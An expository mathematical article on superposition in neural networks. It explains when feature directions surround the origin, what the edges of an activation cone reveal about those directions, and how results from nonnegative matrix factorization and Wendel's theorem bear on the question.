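# Feature directions that surround the origin: what activation data can and cannot reveal about them

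## What does it mean for feature directions to surround the origin?

A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer the input takes the form of a list of numbers. That list is the activation: a vector h with d entries, or a point in d-dimensional space. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute, often starts from the assumption that an activation is a sum of contributions from *features*, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a floppy ear". Feature i has a strength x_i, a nonnegative number that is zero when the feature is absent. It also has a feature direction w_i, a fixed vector that it adds to the activation once per unit of strength. With n features this gives

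h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n = Wx, with every x_i ≥ 0,

where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. The formula is an idealisation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point to evidence from language models that does not fit it, such as quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that take up several dimensions at once.

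A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. A network with more features than dimensions (n greater than d) therefore has to let some directions overlap, and researchers call this superposition. The price is interference: anyone who measures an activation along one direction also picks up part of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. (Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a single decoder must also recover each strength to a stated accuracy. Here superposition just means n > d.)

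Overlapping feature directions may all lean to one side of the origin, so that their nonnegative sums fill a wedge with visible edges. They can also point every way around the origin, in which case their nonnegative sums reach every point of the space and the set of possible activations has no edges. The best-known small example of superposition is of this second kind.

### The toy model and its pentagon

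Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a network would store more features than it has dimensions, and trained networks small enough for anyone to inspect every weight. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they generated artificial ones. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. In the basic setup the features are independent. A linear layer squeezes the n strengths into d numbers, h = Wx, and an output layer tries to get the strengths back using the same matrix transposed:

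y = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of n biases that training adjusts along with W. The two layers share one matrix ("tied weights"), which removes any doubt about which vector represents feature i: it is column i of W. Training minimises the average over inputs of

Σ_i I_i (x_i − y_i)^2,

where I_i is the importance of feature i, a weight on its squared error. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution of strengths an arbitrary choice, and remark that an exponential or power-law distribution would be natural too. The choice matters more than it seems to, since uniform strengths stop at 1 and exponential ones have no upper limit.

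With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on sparsity. In a run with features of unequal importance, the network trained on dense inputs gave the two most important features an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The pentagon is regular when the five features have equal importance and each is active on 5% of inputs. At that rate, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and around 2% have two or more, so the network rarely has to separate features that are active together.

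Gradient descent did not reach this solution reliably, and Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss. The trained directions are not exactly of length one, because training offsets them against a small negative bias. The pentagon is one of several shapes that their models settle into. It is a 2022 result about a network with ten weights and five biases, and they thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The pentagon has nonetheless become the standard picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, and Shi and colleagues both use five directions in a plane to illustrate superposition.

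Setting every length to one gives the unit pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart.

| Direction | Angle | Coordinates | Inner product with w_1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w_1 | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| w_2 | 72° | (0.309, 0.951) | 0.309 |
| w_3 | 144° | (−0.809, 0.588) | −0.809 |
| w_4 | 216° | (−0.809, −0.588) | −0.809 |
| w_5 | 288° | (0.309, −0.951) | 0.309 |

By symmetry, every direction has an inner product of 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two, and these inner products are the interference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, works through the case in which features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The activation is (1.309, 0.951), and measuring it along w_1 gives 1.31, although feature 1's true strength is 1. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, the same measurement gives 0.19.

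The five directions sum to zero. Their first coordinates give 1 + 0.309 − 0.809 − 0.809 + 0.309 = 0, and their second coordinates cancel in pairs. An input with all five features at equal strength therefore produces h = 0, the same activation as an input with no features. Shi and colleagues make the same point with three directions 120° apart, and add that no decoder can separate the two inputs.

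### Hulls, cones and their edges

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. It consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A vertex is a corner of the hull, a point that is not a weighted average of other points in it.

The cone of the same vectors is the set of all their nonnegative combinations, with no condition on the sum of the coefficients. So if the strengths can be any nonnegative numbers, the set of possible activations h = Wx is exactly the cone of the feature directions.

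For any positive t, the cone of a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (t, t) is the upper-right quarter of the plane, because c = ta + tb already lies in the cone of a and b. Their hull, however, depends on t. At t = 1 it is a triangle with c at one corner. At t = 0.5, c is the midpoint of the segment from a to b, so it is no longer a vertex. Changing the length of a vector can therefore create or destroy a vertex of the hull, but it does not change the cone.

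The edges of a cone are its extreme rays. A half-line from the origin within the cone is an extreme ray if two vectors in the cone can sum to a point on it only when both vectors lie on it. The quarter-plane has two extreme rays, through a and through b. To see this for a, suppose that (1, 0) = p + q with p and q in the quarter-plane. Neither has a negative coordinate, so both second coordinates must be zero, and p and q lie on the half-line through a. The half-line through c is not an extreme ray, since c is the sum of ta and tb.

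A cone is pointed if it contains no complete line through the origin. The quarter-plane is pointed. If we include (−1, 0) as a third vector alongside a and b, the cone becomes the upper half-plane, which is not pointed because it contains the whole horizontal axis. The half-plane has a boundary but no extreme rays. For example, the boundary point (1, 0) equals (2, 0) + (−1, 0), and (−1, 0) is not on the half-line through a. If we also include (0, −1), the cone becomes the entire plane, which has no boundary.

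### Tests for surrounding the origin

Directions surround the origin when the origin lies in the interior of their convex hull, with some room on every side. For the pentagon a drawing settles the matter: the hull is the pentagon itself, and the origin is its centre, at distance 0.809 from each side. In a space of a thousand dimensions a drawing is no help, and it is useful to have other forms of the condition. For directions w_1, …, w_n in d dimensions, these four statements are equivalent:

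1. The origin lies in the interior of the convex hull of the directions.
2. Every vector in the space is a nonnegative combination of the directions, so their cone is the whole space.
3. W has rank d, and Wc = 0 for some vector c whose entries are all strictly positive.
4. No nonzero vector u satisfies u·w_i ≥ 0 for every i.

(1 implies 2.) Suppose the hull contains a small ball around the origin. For any vector v, a small enough positive multiple of v lies inside that ball, so it is a weighted average of the directions. Scaling the weights back up gives v as a nonnegative combination of the directions.

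(2 implies 3.) Suppose the cone is the whole space. Then the directions span it, so W has rank d. The vector −(w_1 + … + w_n) is also in the cone, so it equals a_1 w_1 + … + a_n w_n with every a_i ≥ 0. Moving everything to one side gives (1 + a_1) w_1 + … + (1 + a_n) w_n = 0, where each coefficient is at least 1.

(3 implies 4.) Suppose u·w_i ≥ 0 for every i. The numbers c_i (u·w_i) sum to u·(Wc) = 0, and none of them is negative, so all of them are zero. Since every c_i is positive, u is orthogonal to every direction w_i. Since W has rank d, u = 0.

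(4 implies 1.) If the origin is not in the interior of the hull, the supporting hyperplane theorem gives a hyperplane through the origin with the entire hull on one side, possibly touching it. The normal pointing to that side is a nonzero u with u·w_i ≥ 0 for every i, which statement 4 rules out.

The pentagon's feature directions surround the origin. W has rank 2, and c = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) solves Wc = 0. The directions are 72° apart, so for any u, one of them lies within 36° of −u, and its inner product with u is at most −0.809 times the length of u.

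Mathematicians say that such directions *positively span* the space. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026) calls them a "positive frame" and credits the systematic theory to Davis. It also distinguishes strictly positive relations, in which every coefficient exceeds zero, from nonnegative relations, in which some coefficients may be zero. Statement 3 needs a strictly positive relation because the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) generate only the upper half-plane, yet they satisfy the nonnegative relation (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = 0, in which (0, 1) has coefficient zero.

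If a positively spanning set needs all of its vectors to span the space, it has at least d + 1 members and at most 2d, a bound that appears in *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026). So directions can surround the origin only if there are more features than dimensions. In the plane, such a set has three or four members, so the pentagon has more directions than it needs. The directions w_1, w_3 and w_4 surround the origin by themselves, because 1.618 w_1 + w_3 + w_4 = 0. Deleting features 2 and 5 from the network therefore leaves the cone of possible activations unchanged, so for directions like these the cone does not determine even the number of features.

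### One-sided directions, and the case in between

Directions that fail to surround the origin can fail in two ways, and the difference matters for anyone looking for edges. (All directions are nonzero from here on.)

| Directions in the plane | Their cone | Position of the origin | Nonnegative, nonzero c with Wc = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | Quarter-plane, pointed | Outside the hull | None |
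| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) | Half-plane, contains a line | On the boundary of the hull | (1, 1, 0), but no strictly positive one |
| The pentagon | Whole plane | Inside the hull | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

The directions lie strictly on one side of the origin if some u has u·w_i > 0 for every i. The cone is then pointed. If v and −v are both in it, then u·v ≥ 0 and u·(−v) ≥ 0, so u·v = 0. Since v is a nonnegative combination of the w_i and every u·w_i is positive, all the coefficients must be zero, so v = 0. *Simplicial and Conical Decomposition of Positively Spanning Sets* (2020) lists the existence of such a u as one of several equivalent conditions on a set of vectors.

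Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) prove in Lemma 1 of *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* that a strictly one-sided u (one whose inner product with every column is positive) exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the columns. If u exists, every weighted average of the columns also has a positive inner product with u, so the origin cannot be one of those averages. Conversely, if the origin is outside the hull, a hyperplane strictly separates the two, and its normal serves as u. When no such u exists, the origin is a weighted average of the columns with some weight λ_j above zero. Solving that equation for −w_j shows that the cone contains both w_j and −w_j, and therefore a complete line.

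A computer can decide whether u exists by solving a linear program, a maximisation under linear inequalities. The unknowns are the d entries of u and one extra number t:

maximise t, subject to u·w_i ≥ t for i = 1, …, n, and −1 ≤ u_j ≤ 1 for j = 1, …, d.

The limits on u_j only keep t from growing forever as u gets longer. Since u = 0 with t = 0 always satisfies the constraints, the best t is never negative. If it is positive, the directions are strictly one-sided and the cone is pointed. If it is zero, as it is for the pentagon, the cone contains a line.

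If the best t is zero, the directions may or may not surround the origin. For example, they do not if the pentagon lies flat in three-dimensional space and a sixth direction points straight up. These six directions have rank 3, but their cone is only the upper half-space, and the vector u pointing up has inner product 0 with the five flat directions and 1 with the sixth. A second linear program, which uses statement 3, distinguishes the two cases: maximise s subject to Wc = 0 and s ≤ c_i ≤ 1 for every i. The directions surround the origin exactly when the best s is positive and W has rank d.

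Neither superposition alone nor the amount of overlap determines which of these cases holds. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the toy-model pentagon as a tight frame, which means that the five matrices w_i w_i^T add up to a multiple of the identity (here 5/2 times it). Each feature therefore takes up 2/5 of a dimension in the measure that Elhage and colleagues proposed. Replacing w_3 and w_4 with their opposites, (0.809, −0.588) and (0.809, 0.588), leaves each matrix w_i w_i^T unchanged, so the new set is still a tight frame and each feature still takes up 2/5 of a dimension. But all five directions now have a positive first coordinate. The linear program returns t = 0.309 with u = (1, 0), and the cone is a pointed wedge between w_2 and w_5. Any statistic that depends only on squared inner products has the same value for both arrangements.

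### Finding the directions and finding the strengths

All of these tests need W as an input. In the toy model, researchers can read W from the weights. For a real network, they usually have a large collection of activations but neither W nor the strengths that produced them, so they have to find both.

One task is to find W from many activations. Signal processing knows it as dictionary learning. Nobody can hope to recover W completely, because renumbering the features changes nothing in the data, and neither does doubling w_i while halving x_i. W is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions fix it apart from this reordering and positive rescaling. (Shi and colleagues also leave the sign of each direction open. With nonnegative strengths, flipping a direction is no longer harmless.)

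The other task is to find x from a single activation when W is known. Levine matches this task to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. It becomes harder when the directions surround the origin. Suppose x is a nonnegative solution of Wx = h, and c is the strictly positive vector with Wc = 0. Then x plus any positive multiple of c is another nonnegative solution. Wang and colleagues give the general result in their Theorem 1: if the origin lies in the hull of the columns, no activation has a unique nonnegative solution.

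In the pentagon, the activation h = 0.5 w_1 = (0.5, 0) can come from feature 1 alone at strength 0.5, from feature 1 at strength 1 with the other four at 0.5 each, or from features 2 and 5 alone at 0.809 each. The toy model's distribution allows all three inputs. Choosing one of them requires an assumption about sparsity. If at most one feature is active, it has to be feature 1.

The toy network only has to recover the feature strengths, because its output layer already contains W^T. Someone who has only the network's activations has to recover W first. Shi and colleagues treat recovering W and recovering the strengths as separate claims that need separate evidence, because a decoder given W can recover the strengths accurately even where the activations don't determine W.

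## When do the edges of the activation cone reveal the feature directions?

Suppose a researcher has a large collection of activations and knows only that each one is a sum of n feature directions weighted by nonnegative strengths. Features may be weak or strong, rare or common, and may occur together in any pattern. She can therefore use only the region of space that the activations occupy. If every combination of nonnegative strengths can occur, that region is the cone of the feature directions, and she has to find W from its edges.

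The edges of the cone can reveal the feature directions when some activations contain a single feature. Such an activation is a *pure sample*, h = x_i w_i, and it points along w_i. Pure samples are common in sparse data, but they are not labeled. A pure sample of feature i can be distinguished from mixtures only if w_i lies on an extreme ray of the cone. In that case, no activation that includes another feature can point the same way.

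### Rescaling the activations onto a slice

A stronger feature only moves its pure sample further out along the same half-line, so it helps to collapse each half-line to a point. For a pointed cone there is a vector u with u·w_i > 0 for every i. Replace each nonzero activation h with h/(u·h), and write p_i for the rescaled direction w_i/(u·w_i). Then

h/(u·h) = λ_1 p_1 + … + λ_n p_n, where λ_i = x_i (u·w_i)/(u·h).

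The λ_i are nonnegative, and they sum to 1 because u·h is the sum of the x_i (u·w_i). Every rescaled activation is therefore a weighted average of the p_i. The rescaled activations all lie on the flat slice of the cone where u·p = 1, which is the convex hull of the p_i. A pure sample of feature i lands on p_i whatever its strength, and the corners of the slice are exactly the points where the cone's extreme rays cross it. For example, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and u = (1, 1), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0.75, 0.25), a quarter of the way from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

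The researcher can find u from the activations without knowing W. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for a vector u that satisfies u·h ≥ 1 for every nonzero activation h, a system of linear inequalities solvable in polynomial time. If the activations include a pure sample of every feature, any solution also satisfies u·w_i > 0 for every i.

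The tutorial *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a direct test for corners. After duplicates are removed, a rescaled point is a corner if it is not a weighted average of the others. Checking this requires solving one optimisation problem per activation, each with about as many unknowns as there are activations, so the test is slow on large collections. Faster greedy methods exist.

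Fu and colleagues also describe the common shortcut of dividing each data vector by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For nonnegative data, this is the slice with u = (1, …, 1). The shortcut fails when W has negative entries, because contributions of opposite sign partly cancel in the sum. A general u avoids this problem if every u·w_i is positive, but if one is barely positive, the division magnifies any noise in that feature's pure samples.

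### When the edges are all of the directions

Assume that every combination of nonnegative strengths can occur, that the researcher knows n, and that no two features have the same direction. A rival set of n directions then fits the same data under the same assumptions exactly when it has the same cone. W is identifiable if and only if the cone is pointed and every w_i lies on an extreme ray. (There is one trivial exception, at the end of the proof.)

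Suppose first that the condition holds. Take any nonzero point on an extreme ray and write it as x_1 w_1 + … + x_n w_n. Each term is in the cone, so by the definition of an extreme ray, every nonzero term lies on that ray. Each extreme ray therefore contains at least one direction from W and, by the same argument, at least one from any rival set. The cone has n extreme rays, so a rival with n directions must have exactly one on each, which means it agrees with W up to order and length.

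Now suppose that the condition fails. There are three cases.

1. The cone is pointed, but some w_j is not on an extreme ray. A pointed cone with finitely many generators is the cone of its extreme rays, and those all pass through other directions. Swapping w_j for any other vector in the cone leaves the cone as it was.
2. The cone contains a line, and some w_i lies outside L, the set of vectors v for which both v and −v are in the cone. A sum of vectors in the cone can lie in L only if every term does, so the directions inside L generate all of L by themselves. Swapping w_i for w_i + v, with v in L, then leaves the cone unchanged, since subtracting v again recovers w_i.
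3. All the directions lie in L. The cone is then the whole space that they span, and rotating the directions within that space does not change it. If the space has at least two dimensions, some rotation gives a different set. In one dimension there are only two directions to choose from, so a pair of opposite features alone on a line is identifiable although its cone has no edges.

More data would not help in any of these cases, because the argument already covers every possible activation. But if the condition holds, one pure sample per feature is enough.

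The result depends on knowing n and on assuming that pure samples exist, meaning that each feature sometimes occurs alone. Without n, the extreme rays of a pointed cone are still feature directions, but the data cannot rule out further features inside the cone. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show why pure samples matter with three data vectors, (2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2). These could be pure samples of three features, or mixtures of the directions (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2). For example, (2, 1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two directions. The cone of these directions is larger than the cone of the data, and only the assumption of pure samples excludes it.

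### The pentagon has no slice

The five directions of the unit pentagon sum to zero, so for any u, the five numbers u·w_i also sum to zero and cannot all be positive.

If we still divide each activation h by u·h with u = (1, 0), the rescaled activations cover the entire vertical line through (1, 0), which has no endpoints to mark the feature directions. Activations whose first coordinate is close to zero land very far up or down this line. The direction w_3 = (−0.809, 0.588) has u·w_3 = −0.809, and dividing by this negative number sends it to (1, −0.727), on the opposite side of the origin. Dividing by the length of h instead doesn't help, because the results cover the whole unit circle, which has no endpoints either.

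Pure samples are plentiful here, but mixtures imitate them, as when features 2 and 5 together give the same activation as feature 1 alone.

Any set of directions that surrounds the origin in the plane has the whole plane as its cone. Examples include a triangle with directions 120° apart, a square, and the reversed pentagon, whose directions are −w_1, …, −w_5. The table shows one way each of these sets can produce the activation (1.309, 0.951), which in the pentagon comes from features 1 and 2 at strength 1.

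| Feature directions | Strengths that give (1.309, 0.951) |
| --- | --- |
| Pentagon | 1 on (1, 0) and 1 on (0.309, 0.951) |
| Square | 1.309 on (1, 0) and 0.951 on (0, 1) |
| Triangle | 1.858 on (1, 0) and 1.098 on (−0.5, 0.866) |
| Reversed pentagon | 1.618 on (0.809, 0.588) |

This activation is a pure sample for the reversed pentagon. A pure sample of the pentagon's feature 1, such as (1, 0), is a mixture of two of the reversed pentagon's features, each at strength 0.618. If strengths can take any nonnegative value in any combination, no amount of data favours any of the four sets over the others.

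### Pointed cones with hidden directions

Pointedness is necessary for full recovery, but it is not sufficient. For example, the one-sided version of the pentagon has −w_3 and −w_4 in place of w_3 and w_4. With u = (1, 0), its five rescaled directions lie on the vertical line through (1, 0), at heights 3.078, 0.727, 0, −0.727 and −3.078. The slice is the segment from −3.078 to 3.078, and its ends are the rescaled w_2 and w_5. The researcher can recover those two directions but not the other three, which could point anywhere in the wedge without changing the cone.

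The same thing happens to any set of three or more directions in a plane. A slice of a pointed cone in a plane is a segment, which has two ends, so the edges can reveal at most two features. In three dimensions the slice is a polygon, which can have any number of corners, so the cone can have more edges than there are dimensions. The method can therefore still work under superposition if there are at least three dimensions and the directions are arranged well.

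### Lifting the pentagon into three dimensions

The pentagon itself gives an example, if the researcher has one more piece of information. Suppose that for each activation she also knows the total strength of all the features, T = x_1 + … + x_5. Adding T as a third coordinate gives

(h, T) = x_1 (w_1, 1) + x_2 (w_2, 1) + … + x_5 (w_5, 1).

The lifted directions (w_i, 1) all have an inner product of 1 with u = (0, 0, 1), so their cone is pointed. Dividing h by T rescales onto the slice, which is the original pentagon with one feature at each corner. All five lifted directions are therefore extreme rays, so the researcher can read off all five features even though there are only three dimensions.

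In the slice, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 each give (0.655, 0.476), the midpoint of the side between w_1 and w_2. All five features at strength 0.5 each give the centre of the pentagon with T = 2.5, so this input can now be distinguished from one with no features. The reversed pentagon also no longer fits the data, because it needs a total strength of at least 1.236 to produce (1, 0), while the pure sample of feature 1 there has T = 1.

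The total has to weight the features fairly evenly. Suppose the third coordinate gives feature 1 weight a and the others weight 1. The slice then contains w_1/a instead of w_1. Once a reaches 3.236, this point lies on the segment between w_2 and w_5 and is no longer a corner.

The toy network does not provide T, because it has only two hidden units and the lift would need a third that sums the strengths.

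### A dedicated direction beside an opposite pair

Some cones contain a line without being the whole space. For example, two features might have opposite directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while a third has its own dimension, (0, 1). The activation is then (x_1 − x_2, x_3), and the cone is the upper half-plane.

The horizontal axis is the only line through the origin that lies entirely in this cone, so the data determine the directions of the pair. They do not determine the dedicated direction, because replacing (0, 1) with (s, 1), for any number s, gives the same cone. The pair can make up any horizontal difference. For example, the activation (0.2, 0.5) could come from feature 3 at 0.5 and feature 1 at 0.2. If the dedicated direction were (3, 1), the same activation could come from feature 3 at 0.5, which contributes (1.5, 0.5), and feature 2 at 1.3.

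Feature 3 has strength 0.5 on both accounts because its strength is the activation's height above the horizontal axis. So the data determine how strongly the dedicated feature is present in each activation, up to scale, but not the feature's direction.

In general, a researcher can find the subspace L of vectors v with both v and −v in the cone, project it out, and apply the slice construction to the remaining cone, which is always pointed. At best, this recovers each direction outside L up to adding a vector in L. For the flat pentagon with a sixth direction pointing straight up, L is the horizontal plane. Adding any horizontal vector to the sixth direction leaves the cone unchanged, and the cone reveals only which plane the five flat directions span.

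### Nonnegative matrix factorization

Signal-processing researchers have written extensively about a closely related problem, nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF). If the N activations are the columns of a d × N matrix H, and the strengths are the columns of an n × N matrix X, then H = WX. NMF is the problem of finding W and X from H, with no negative entries in either. In satellite imaging, for example, a column of H is the light one pixel reflects at many wavelengths, and a column of W is the spectrum of one material. A pixel that contains a single material is a pure sample, and Fu and colleagues report that researchers in that field were using such "pure pixels" well before the condition had a name in NMF.

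Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, asked when the factorization is unique. They first note that nonnegative strengths alone never make it unique, because any cone with linearly independent generators sits inside a larger one that contains the same data. Requiring W ≥ 0 as well keeps the cone inside the nonnegative orthant, the set of vectors with no negative entry. Many solutions still remain if every entry of the data is strictly positive, since the orthant can then shrink slightly and still contain all the data. Uniqueness therefore requires some of the data to lie on the orthant's faces.

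Their main theorem concerns images built from parts that can each take several positions. The factorization is unique if every part in every position has a pixel that no other part or position uses, and if the dataset contains every combination of positions. They tested this on 256 images of a stick figure whose four limbs can each take four positions. A standard NMF algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but several included faint copies of the torso, which is in every image and so breaks the theorem's conditions. The dataset has no pure samples, because every image contains four limbs. The constraint W ≥ 0 takes the place of the pure samples used in the slice construction.

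A later condition weakens the need for pure samples in another way, and also permits negative entries in W. Fu and colleagues call the strengths *sufficiently scattered* if the cone of the columns of X contains the "ice-cream cone" of vectors x with

x_1 + … + x_n ≥ √(n − 1) ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, together with a technical condition that excludes borderline cases. With three features, the slice x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1 of the possible strengths is a triangle with the pure samples at its corners, and the ice-cream cone cuts it in the inscribed circle. The data have to surround the circle, but they need not reach the corners.

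Suppose no activation is pure, but every pair of features sometimes occurs without the third, in the ratios 3:1 and 1:3. These six mixtures form a hexagon that contains the circle, with a gap between the two near each corner of the triangle, so the condition holds. If the ratios are 2:1 and 1:2 instead, all six sides of the hexagon touch the circle. An upside-down copy of the triangle then encloses the hexagon as tightly as the original does, so the condition fails. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, but Fu and colleagues note that random strengths with at least n − 1 zeros per feature satisfy it with very high probability.

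If the strengths are sufficiently scattered and W and X both have rank n, the researcher can recover W by minimising det(WᵀW) over all exact factorizations in which X ≥ 0 and each feature's strengths sum to the same fixed number across the dataset. The determinant measures how widely the directions spread, so minimising it selects the tightest cone around the data instead of the larger ones that Donoho and Stodden worried about.

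None of this carries over directly to superposition. Gillis and Rajkó note that most identifiability results assume that the number of parts equals the rank of the data. This is reasonable for satellite images, which have fewer materials than wavelengths, but in superposition n exceeds d, so W cannot have rank n. The assumption also rules out the two obstacles that superposition creates, cones without edges and directions hidden inside a cone. If n directions are linearly independent, some u has u·w_i = 1 for all of them, so the cone is pointed. Each vector in the cone also has only one set of coefficients, so every direction is an extreme ray. The determinant criterion fails when n exceeds d, because WᵀW is then an n × n matrix of rank at most d and its determinant is zero for every candidate W. For both the pentagon and the reversed pentagon, WᵀW is a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2.

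### Letting the directions have negative entries

The model h = Wx, where the entries of W can have any sign, matches semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, in which only X has to be nonnegative. Gillis and Kumar showed that data of rank r can be factored exactly with r directions if and only if all the nonzero data lie strictly inside a half-space, meaning that some vector u has a positive inner product with every nonzero data point. Otherwise, r + 1 directions suffice.

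In the plane, the construction for r + 1 uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and minus their sum, (−1, −1). Any activation is a combination of the first two, possibly with negative coefficients. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged, so we can add enough to make none of them negative. For example, the pentagon's w_3 = (−0.809, 0.588) starts with coefficients −0.809, 0.588 and 0, and adding 0.809 to each gives 0, 1.397 and 0.809.

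The three directions in this example are unrelated to the pentagon, yet they reproduce every activation exactly, so a perfect reconstruction with nonnegative strengths is no evidence that the directions are right. Searching for the smallest number of directions does not help either, since that number is three for pentagon data. It is also three for the lifted pentagon, because a triangle can be drawn around the pentagon, even though the edges of the lifted data reveal all five directions.

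In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) proved what they believe is the first necessary and sufficient identifiability condition for a form of semi-nonnegative factorization. They study an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. The hidden activities must be nonnegative and the reconstruction must be exact. Among networks that meet these constraints, the optimal one minimises the average squared activity plus a multiple of the squared weights. In this optimum, each hidden unit follows at most one source (their word for a feature) and at least one unit follows each source, if and only if the sources are "tightly scattered", meaning that the convex hull of the source values, after subtracting their means, contains a certain ellipsoid and meets it only in a prescribed way along the axes.

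Unlike the ice-cream cone, the ellipsoid depends on the overlaps between the directions, so the same source values can be recoverable with one W and not with another. The theorem relies on the penalty on activity and weights, not only on nonnegativity, to select one factorization among many. It also requires that W have full column rank and that there be fewer sources than dimensions, which again excludes superposition.

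Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) nonetheless applied semi-nonnegative factorization to language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They factorized the neuron activations inside the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers) of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They chose this method because it allows negative activations but keeps the strengths nonnegative, which tends to give additive, readable parts. They looked for between 100 and 400 directions and kept only the largest entries of each, so that each direction involved few neurons.

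To test a direction, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe the text that activated it most, then write five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the directions matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. When added to a running model to steer its output, the directions outperformed those from sparse autoencoders, the most widely used method for finding feature directions.

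This is good evidence that the directions are useful, but weaker evidence that they are the model's own feature directions, because nobody knows the true W and the factorization is approximate. The method also returns at most 400 directions for thousands of neurons, so n is far below d. The geometry is favourable in that case, but a model in superposition would have many more features than the factorization can return.

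### ReLU activations and mean subtraction

Some activations lie in a pointed cone by construction. If the final step in computing h is a ReLU, no entry of h is negative, and u = (1, …, 1) has a positive inner product with every nonzero activation. Any feature that can occur alone then has a direction with no negative entries. The directions in the toy model's pentagon can have negative entries because the model applies its ReLU to the output rather than the hidden layer. Many language models replace the plain ReLU with smoother functions or extra gating, so their neuron activations can be negative.

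A ReLU guarantees that the activation cone is pointed, but the feature directions may not all be its edges. With two neurons, for example, the cone fits inside a quarter-plane and has at most two edges, however many features there are.

Analysts often subtract the mean activation from a dataset before they study it, which can also undo the guarantee. The centred activations sum to zero, so by the third of the equivalent tests for surrounding the origin (a strictly positive combination that vanishes), they surround the origin in whatever space they span. Their cone is therefore never pointed, unless all the activations were identical. For instance, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie in a quarter-plane with two edges. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it moves the points to the corners of a square around the origin, so their cone becomes the whole plane. An analyst who has kept the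 mean can add it back to recover the original cone.

Layer normalization, a standard step in many transformers, instead subtracts the average of an activation's own entries from each entry. It also divides by a positive number, which does not change the direction. Suppose three features each have their own neuron, so their directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their cone is pointed, and all three directions are edges. After the subtraction, they become (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) and its two rearrangements, which lie 120° apart in a plane and sum to zero. The subtraction has removed the component along (1, 1, 1), and with it the total strength of the three features. Adding that total back as an extra coordinate would restore the edges, as it does for the pentagon.

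## How often do feature directions surround the origin?

Vertex finding has nothing to work with when the feature directions surround the origin, so it matters how common that arrangement is. Random directions are a useful baseline. Draw n of them independently in d dimensions, from a distribution under which every direction is as likely as its opposite and any d of the draws are linearly independent (a Gaussian will do). Wendel's theorem, from 1962, gives the probability that all n lie in some half-space:

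p(n, d) = 2^−(n−1) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. As Hug and Schneider (2021), in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones*, note, this is also the probability that the cone of the directions is not the whole space. Random directions therefore surround the origin with probability 1 − p(n, d). The in-between case, a cone that contains a line but does not fill the space, has probability zero.

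The directions do not even have to be independent. *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) points out that Wendel's original version requires only that flipping the sign of any one direction leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

### Counting sign patterns

Morrison (2013), in *From bocce to positivity*, gives a proof by counting. Given n fixed lines through the origin, there are 2^n ways to pick one of the two directions along each line. The symmetry assumption makes these choices equally likely, so p(n, d) is the fraction of them that put all n directions on one side.

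A choice is one-sided if some vector u has a positive inner product with every chosen direction. The n hyperplanes through the origin perpendicular to the lines cut the space into regions. Moving u within a region does not change the sign of any inner product, and crossing a hyperplane changes exactly one sign. So the regions correspond one-to-one with the one-sided choices, and there are r(n, d) of each.

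To count the regions, add the last hyperplane to the other n−1. It creates one new region for each old region that it cuts in two. The new hyperplane is itself a space of d−1 dimensions, which the others divide into r(n−1, d−1) pieces, and each piece cuts one old region. Hence

r(n, d) = r(n−1, d) + r(n−1, d−1).

A single hyperplane makes two regions, and on a line (d = 1) there are always two regions. The solution is r(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]. Dividing by 2^n gives Wendel's formula.

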